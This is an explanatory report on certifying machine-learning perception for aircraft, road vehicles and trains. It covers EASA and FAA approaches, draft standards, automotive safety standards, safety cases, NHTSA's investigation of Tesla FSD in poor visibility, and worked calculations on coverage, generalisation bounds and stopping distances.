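The standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. The evidence it requires depends on the software's assurance level, which the aircraft's safety assessment sets according to the worst effect a fault could have.

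| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and each condition's separate effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | Every statement |
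| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | No coverage target |
| E | No effect on safety | No coverage target |

At the higher levels, engineers write requirements in increasing detail, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains why each step fails for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote it, are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

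Engineers can require an offset error below 1 metre, but they cannot write the more detailed requirements in terms of pixels, so they cannot trace individual neural network weights to such requirements.

Coverage fails for a different reason. A line of ordinary code might stop the aircraft if the offset exceeds 1.5 metres or the camera has failed. At level A, this line needs three tests: a large offset with a working camera, a small offset with a failed camera, and a small offset with a working camera. If the requirements-based tests never reach a line of code, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements.

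A neural network runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The two-neuron network from the discussion of proofs, ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), should output 2a whatever the brightness b. A test with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 activates both neurons and gives the right answer, 1.0, but it does not reveal the error at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, where the network outputs 1.0 instead of 0.8.

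### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA defines learning assurance as the planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to new data and be robust.

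The process is W-shaped. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA developed the W with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds camera systems for aircraft. The W adds a second V so that engineers verify the trained model before building it into the aircraft's software. The steps for the taxiway network are as follows.

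1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from the aircraft's, and define the operational design domain.
2. They write requirements for the data, then collect and label images and divide them into independent training, validation and test sets.
3. They train the network, using the validation set to choose settings such as β.
4. They verify the trained network on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
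5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They verify the converted network, and then the whole system.

Conversion can change the weights slightly, which can break invariance. If it changed the weight on b in the small network's first neuron from 1 to 0.98, brightness would no longer cancel, and the output with both neurons active would be 2a − 0.02b. The team should therefore repeat its invariance tests on the converted network.

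#### Data

EASA asks for data requirements that cover accuracy, resolution, labelling, origin, protection from corruption, completeness and representativeness. For the taxiway, accuracy includes that of the measured offset attached to each image. The data must also suit the period when the system will be used, so images taken before an airport repainted its lines may no longer qualify.

The concept paper comes closest to addressing nuisance variables where it defines the operating domain. It suggests adding parameters for the camera itself, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Because the range of one parameter may depend on another, it also calls for experts to review these dependencies. In that review, experts could notice that every dim image in a dataset shows the aircraft right of the line.

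Augmentation can fill gaps in the data, and EASA's examples include rotating, flipping and cropping images. EASA also asks for a mechanism to ensure that data still meet their requirements after any transformation. This should catch, for example, a taxiway image that was flipped without reversing the sign of its offset label.

Training for invariance can conflict with the need for representative data. Reweighting makes every combination of light and offset equally common, but some combinations are rare in service. A team can train on balanced data and test on a representative set, but it then needs extra tests for rare conditions. If 5% of taxiing happens at dusk, a representative set of 10,000 images contains only about 500 from dusk.

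#### Generalisation

One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, asks for quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse the network could perform on new data than on the data the team has. Suppose a failure is any error above 0.5 metres. With N independent test images drawn from the conditions of service, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

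For 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points, so an observed rate of 1% means a true rate of at most 2.2%. For the 500 dusk images alone, the margin is 5.5 points. Exact calculations give somewhat tighter limits.

This bound requires images that played no part in training. Another kind uses the training images themselves and allows for the network's capacity to memorise them. If the network's weights take up B bits, a simple version is

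true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

A network with a million 32-bit weights has B = 32 million. With 10,000 images, the margin is about 33, which is useless because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 110 billion images. More refined theories give smaller numbers, but the example shows why developers rely heavily on held-out tests.

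EASA acknowledges that current technology may not yet be able to meet some of its objectives. It managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting them. The project covered generalisation, data completeness and robustness. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote the final report, which EASA has published.

#### Robustness and explainability

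Bezzecchi and colleagues describe robustness as covering both small disturbances, such as pixel noise, and adverse or abnormal situations. Metamorphic weather tests contribute evidence of robustness. EASA is also exploring formal proofs and runtime monitors as ways to show compliance.

Explainability requires showing engineers, regulators and accident investigators how the network's outputs depend on its inputs, and giving pilots information suited to the moment, such as a warning that glare has made the offset unreliable. EASA also requires the system to record data to monitor safety in service and help investigate accidents.

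### Where evidence of invariance fits

EASA's definition of learning assurance mentions performance, generalisation and robustness, but not what the internal code z contains. A test of the offset estimate in changing light therefore addresses robustness directly, while a probe that finds no information in z about the light is only supporting evidence.

| What EASA asks for | What invariance work contributes | What remains to be shown |
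|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the operating domain (DA-03) | A list of nuisances and their ranges | That the list has no important gaps |
| Data requirements (DA-04) | A check for accidental correlation between light and offset | Accurate labels and a match with service |
| Generalisation bounds (LM-04) | Errors in conditions held out from training | A numerical bound for the conditions of service |
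| Robustness | Weather tests, and proofs over stated ranges | Behaviour in conditions nobody recorded or simulated |
| Explainability for engineers | Probes, and tests that change one variable at a time | The causes of the errors that remain |
| Unchanged behaviour after conversion (LM-06) | Nothing until the team repeats its tests | That the converted network performs as well |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs (DA-02) | Nothing, and an invariant code may hinder it | That a separate monitor works |

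A team can write invariance as a requirement, for example that the estimate must move by less than 0.1 metres when brightness varies between stated limits. EASA calls a requirement that arises during development "derived" if it does not trace back to a higher-level one. The team has to validate derived requirements and pass them to the engineers who assess the aircraft's safety, who can judge whether 0.1 metres is tight enough.

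Invariance does nothing for other parts of EASA's framework, including information security, pilot training and the division of responsibility between pilot and machine.

### The two highest assurance levels

According to the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept learned components only if they contain no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, the limit is level D. EASA says it set these limits because it has little experience of such systems in operation and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels do not yet exist.

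A separate scale, from 1 to 3, describes how much authority the AI has. The taxiway system is at Level 1 if it only shows the pilot an offset, and at Level 2 if it steers while the pilot supervises and can override it. Steering without that supervision is Level 3, which the 2024 paper does not cover.

An advisory display might qualify for assurance level C or D. A network that steers an airliner could need level A or B if a wrong estimate might send the aircraft off a runway at speed, and EASA would not accept a network at those levels. EASA does not let the developer avoid this by giving the network a lower level than the learned component that contains it.

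The exclusion still appears to stand. EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems as additions but does not mention admitting levels A and B. A summary that EASA (2026) prepared for Asian and Pacific regulators in September does not announce a change either. The industry's draft standard also stops at level C for aircraft.

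### The FAA's case-by-case route

EASA began with general guidance, publishing its first AI roadmap in 2020 and its first concept paper in 2021. It can also handle individual applications before formal rules exist. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition tied to EASA's rules for small aeroplanes, requires an applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first concept paper. EASA issued the special condition because the existing rules did not adequately cover explainability or ethics.

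The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap keeps existing methods wherever they work, starts with uses where errors do little harm, and initially covers only networks that stop learning before they enter service. When an existing method does not fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on another in a document called an issue paper.

Collins Aerospace used this route for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D. Collins described the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results in a white paper, and the FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could show compliance.

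Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. However, they report that the FAA approved a method of compliance and do not mention approval of a finished product. The case is also much easier than camera-based perception, because Collins can run the original algorithm to find the right answer for any input, while no algorithm gives the true offset for an arbitrary taxiway image.

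The two regulators also emphasise different evidence. The FAA is concerned that the draft industry standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. It has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the operating domain
- expected error in use
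- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- completeness of the data

Under this approach, a team would gain little from showing only that it trained its taxiway network with an information bottleneck. It would need to measure how much the network's estimate shifts when the light changes. A network that ignored the offset as well as the light would fail the precision requirement.

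If the two approaches remain different, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost could keep useful systems out of aircraft. They recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the two regulators' existing agreement to recognise each other's findings.

### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that the rules cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

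Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that the second proposal was still to come. Comments on the third concept paper closed on 12 August.

The joint industry standard has also taken longer than planned. EUROCAE, a European standards body, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. The industry hopes European and American regulators will accept it as they accept DO-178C.

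SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that covers only supervised learning completed before the system enters service. A first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June.

In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A supporting document of worked use cases, originally due in the second quarter of 2026, had moved to June 2027. The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its own rules.

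Even once the standard is published, it may not match EASA's 2024 paper. The draft covers air traffic software up to SWAL 2, the second-highest assurance level for such software, but EASA's paper excludes that level.

### Daedalean's traffic detector

Daedalean's visual traffic detection system uses cameras and neural networks to find nearby aircraft, drones and birds, including those that do not broadcast their position, and alerts the pilot. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, began as a joint product with the American company Avidyne, and the helicopter version is Ailumina Vista. Daedalean is seeking approval for both at level C, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*.

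In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes* reports that EASA was to review the application at the same time. Daedalean later applied separately to EASA for Ailumina Vista. AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025) names the Brazilian operator Helisul as the planned first user.

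Software projects of this kind normally go through four audits, which examine the plans, the development, the verification and the final evidence. Daedalean had completed two by June 2025. The third was due to begin that summer, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. That audit would normally examine the test results, including those for different weather and light.

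Daedalean appears to have missed its target date. EASA's AI programme manager said the agency's framework made a first approval possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, was still aiming for the end of that year when he spoke to Scerri (2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*).

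Gouverneur also said the cameras keep working when insects or dust partly cover the lens. AOPA reports that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain but performs worse as visibility falls, and that Daedalean is adding infrared cameras. Neither article gives detection rates for different conditions.

Daedalean fixes its networks before installation, so the same input always gives the same output. But two camera images of the same scene are almost never identical, and a fixed network can give different answers to them. AOPA's conclusion that the system is always predictable therefore does not follow for new images.

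Destinus (2026), a maker of uncrewed aircraft, completed its purchase of Daedalean in January for 180 million Swiss francs and said that work on civil aviation would continue alongside defence. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected learned systems that warn of runway overruns to win approval before those that detect traffic.

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of an approval for PilotEye, Ailumina Vista or any other safety-critical learned perception system in civil aviation. The most recent explicit statement that no safety-critical AI had been certified came from AOPA in October 2025, so an unpublicised approval remains possible.

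## Seeking approval for road vehicles and trains

Because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA acts mainly after a model is on sale, by auditing the evidence, investigating crashes and seeking recalls. In Europe and many other places, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, a process called type approval. Neither system normally certifies a perception network on its own, so evidence about the network forms part of the case for the whole driving system.

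### Checks before and after sale

NHTSA began its audit of Tesla's Cybercab only when the car entered service, which shows how the American system works. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA is examining the technical data behind Tesla's certification, and how far Tesla relied on the position that some standards don't apply to a car without conventional controls.

Authorities in the European Union have been able to approve fully automated vehicles since 2022, but each vehicle type is limited to 1,500 registrations per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) starts to lift that limit, first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

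The valet-parking tests leave nuisance variables largely to the approval authority. In one collision test, the testers place an object in the car's path at eight specified positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, but the test description doesn't specify the lighting. The manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that the system can detect, while the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may add conditions. The car therefore has to detect a child against low sun at a garage exit only if the authority adds that condition.

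### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for common rules on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The rules do not cover systems that only assist a driver.

The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a vehicle produced in one country under the 1958 agreement can be sold in the other member countries without further controls. The United States, China and Canada are outside that agreement and voted to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

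NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, under the 1998 agreement, each country is next expected to start adopting some or all of the rules into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so gives the forum written reasons. The American vote therefore did not replace self-certification.

The version for the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. The United Nations circulated it as draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026 and gave countries six months to object. It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

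An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor its vehicles after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

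GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafting group's co-chair told the forum the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. So a manufacturer will probably have to propose and defend its own limit on how far a lane estimate may shift when the sun comes out.

Guidance on acceptable evidence was still in draft in mid-2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a restructured version was expected in September. Until authorities agree on that guidance, each could reasonably demand different evidence about fog.

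### What the standards require of perception

Four industry standards cover different ways a perception system can be unsafe. The examples below concern a network that estimates a car's offset from the centre of its lane.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A memory error corrupts the estimate |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault, and foreseeable misuse | Everything works as built, but in low sun the network follows a tyre mark |
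| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | Low sun appears in the training images only when the car is left of centre |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | The manufacturer has not explained why its list of weather conditions is complete |

A network's response to a nuisance variable usually falls under ISO 21448, because no part has broken. Engineers may overlook the problem if they have already rated the component under ISO 26262.

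That rating combines three scores. Severity runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain). Exposure, the likelihood of the dangerous situation, runs from E1 to E4. Difficulty of control runs from C1 to C3. Adding the three numbers gives the same level as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM, for quality management, and carries no special safety requirements.

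Suppose a car steers out of its lane on a motorway. If the injuries could be fatal, the situation is common and the driver could not correct the steering, the total is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. If a driver with hands on the wheel could normally correct it, the total is 9, or ASIL C. The same network may therefore need a stricter rating when the carmaker stops relying on the driver.

### A hazard in a component rated as harmless

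*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while remaining responsible for the car. Perception checks the lane markings and the shape of the road, and should allow the feature to start only inside its operational design domain, for example on a divided highway with clear markings.

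1. **Hazard.** Perception wrongly concludes that the car is inside its domain. The feature starts, and the driver lets go of the wheel when the car still needs manual steering.
2. **Rating for faults.** Because the driver is responsible, the ISO 26262 analysis gives QM.
3. **Rating for insufficient performance.** The ISO 21448 analysis gives severity 2 and control 2. Both are above zero, so the team has to compare the remaining risk with a criterion for acceptable risk.
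4. **Cause.** A tree of possible causes leads back to a hidden problem in what the network learned.
5. **Remedy.** Assuming that the risk is too high, the team adds a requirement for different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its domain.

The criterion in step 3 can come from several principles. One requires the new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces, and another requires its benefits to outweigh any risks it adds. Engineers then turn the principle into a measurable target for each class of scenario, such as a maximum rate of false activations in low sun.

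The QM rating also depends on how common the situation is. With severity 2 and control 2, the total stays below 7 only if exposure is E1 or E2, and at E3 the feature would need ASIL A. If low sun on an ordinary commute were enough to cause the misjudgement, the exposure score might have to rise.

Abbaspour and colleagues show how to reason about the hazard, but they assume rather than measure that the risk exceeds the criterion, and they do not report how often a real network misjudges its domain.

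### What a safety case for invariance contains

A safety case sets out claims, the evidence for each and the argument that connects them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for a learned component of SMIRK, an experimental emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object ahead, a neural network classifies it from the camera image as a pedestrian or not, and a novelty detector rejects images unlike the training data.

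Some of SMIRK's requirements are invariance claims, because the network must recognise pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. The team followed a University of York method that groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For pose, completeness means the images cover every pose in the domain, and balance means no pose is too rare for the network to learn or for the team to test. The team also tested subsets of the data separately.

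The domain is deliberately limited to a simple road in clear daylight, so the case does not cover fog or night. All the images came from the simulator, so the case also cannot show that the network would recognise a pedestrian through a real, dirty lens.

A lane network for a real car would need a broader case. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a centred car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the controller can tolerate an offset error of 0.3 metres, the main claim could be that, in any daylight within the domain, the error stays within 0.3 metres or the car warns the driver in time.

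| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of light conditions is complete enough | Domain definition, expert review, reports from the fleet | A crash in a condition missing from the list, such as reflections from a wet tunnel wall |
| The data do not link light to offset | Counts of images for each combination of light and offset | A camera that was mounted off-centre on the cars that drove at dusk |
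| Light does not push the error past 0.3 metres | Real drives at measured positions, reported for each condition | Good average results with a cluster of errors at one junction |
| The estimate follows the line and not a substitute | Drives at known offsets, and tests with tyre marks or old paint | A network that reports zero on every image |
| The car warns in time when glare hides the line | Measured delay from the onset of glare to the warning, and from the warning to the driver's response | A warning that comes too late, or that drivers do not notice |

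The last claim concerns the driver as well as the network, and invariance training cannot support it. It is also at issue in the main American investigation of visibility.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened that investigation on 17 October 2024. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance system, which relies on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA had received reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

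The alleged defect is that FSD's degradation detection system, a kind of runtime monitor, failed to recognise that the cameras had lost sight of the road and to warn the driver properly. When the first stage ended on 18 March 2026, the number of crashes had risen to nine. In each of the additional crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

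Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could give it grounds to seek a recall, as Transport Topics reported. The analysis covered 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, according to NHTSA's opening document (2026). NHTSA also planned to examine six more incidents that might be related, according to CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026).

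The latest official document is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026. It defines reduced visibility as light or airborne matter that the car cannot clear and that keeps the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. The definition is close to the distinction between a nuisance that leaves the line visible and one that hides it.

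Several of the requests in the letter match evidence that a safety case would contain:

- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training, validation and test data contain
- how often the monitor was right, missed a problem or raised a false alarm, and at what threshold
- how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage

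NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but may have this effect. The agency also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes matter because a monitor that detects glare correctly can still fail if the driver does not notice the warning.

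The letter also quotes public claims about the system, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. If a manufacturer does not say which conditions lie outside the domain, its engineers have no boundary for the monitor to check.

Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. As of early December, there was no public record of a recall or of the investigation closing.

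### What crash records can and cannot show

Nine crashes are enough to establish that the failure happens on public roads, and their details can show how it happens. Estimating how often it happens also requires exposure data, meaning how far the cars drove in each condition.

Suppose a fleet has 90 crashes, 9 in poor visibility and 81 in clear conditions. The relative risk of driving in poor visibility then depends entirely on what share of its miles the fleet drove in each condition.

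| Share of mileage in poor visibility | Crash rate compared with clear conditions |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5.4 times as high |
| 10% | the same |
| 20% | 0.44 times as high |

NHTSA has asked Tesla for mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather. A complete answer would be enough to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but calculating one for FSD in fog would also require matching the times and places of the drives with weather records.

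Even then, the comparison could be misleading. Drivers may switch the system off in thick fog, so most of its fog mileage would come from lighter fog. They also correct errors before a crash, so crash counts understate perception failures. A driverless version of the system would have no driver to correct those errors.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to go unreported.

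Outsiders can check little of this. When the investigation was upgraded in March, nearly all of the 55 documents on its public page were either fully redacted or contained requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem with later reports in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A record that the system was engaged does not show whether the system, light or weather caused the crash.

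In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years, simplify it, and focus it more on safety-critical information. The most useful addition for research on nuisance variables would be mileage broken down by light and weather conditions.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) studied vehicles from more than one company in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. Vehicles with automated driving had lower odds of a crash than human-driven ones in most of the situations studied, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk. This is a reason to examine low light closely, though the study compared recorded crashes rather than crashes per kilometre. If automated fleets did more of their driving at dusk than other cars, the ratio would rise even if their perception worked equally well all day.

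### Driverless trains

A train does not need to estimate its offset, because the rails steer it. Many driverless metros need little visual perception, since fences and platform doors keep people off the track and a signalling system keeps trains apart. But on an open main line, a driverless train has to detect people, vehicles and fallen trees, and it takes far longer to stop than a car.

The table compares a car with a train and leaves out reaction time. It assumes a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, and air clear enough that an object 1,235 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast.

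| | Car at 100 km/h | Train at 160 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 5 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| Stopping distance | 77 m | 1,235 m |
| Width of a 1-metre obstacle at that distance | 22 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| Contrast left at that distance | 83% | 5% |

The haze barely affects the car's camera, but it nearly hides the obstacle from the train's. Training for invariance cannot restore information that the image does not contain. A lens with a 5-degree view would widen the obstacle to about 18 pixels, but it would not restore the contrast. It would also cover only a narrow strip of the scene and could miss the track around a bend.

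Slowing down helps more. The train could stop within 300 metres if it travelled at no more than about 79 km/h. But human drivers do not usually slow down this much in fog. They rely on signals to show that the line ahead is free of other trains, and often cannot see as far ahead as they need to stop. A camera system that only matched a driver's eyesight would therefore fail to prevent some collisions with people or fallen trees. Sensors beside the track, for example at level crossings, can report an obstacle long before the train's camera could see it.

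The fixed route makes other parts of the safety case easier. Engineers can record the whole line in different seasons and at different times of day, and survey the exact position of the rails. They can then compare each new image with a stored one of the same place to look for anything new on the track.

The same repetition can teach a network to rely on the scenery along the line instead of the appearance of a clear track. Freshly cut trees may then cause a false alarm, and the network may miss an obstacle that blends into familiar scenery. A team can test for this by holding out whole stretches of line and whole weather conditions from training, and by placing test objects on the track at the full stopping distance.
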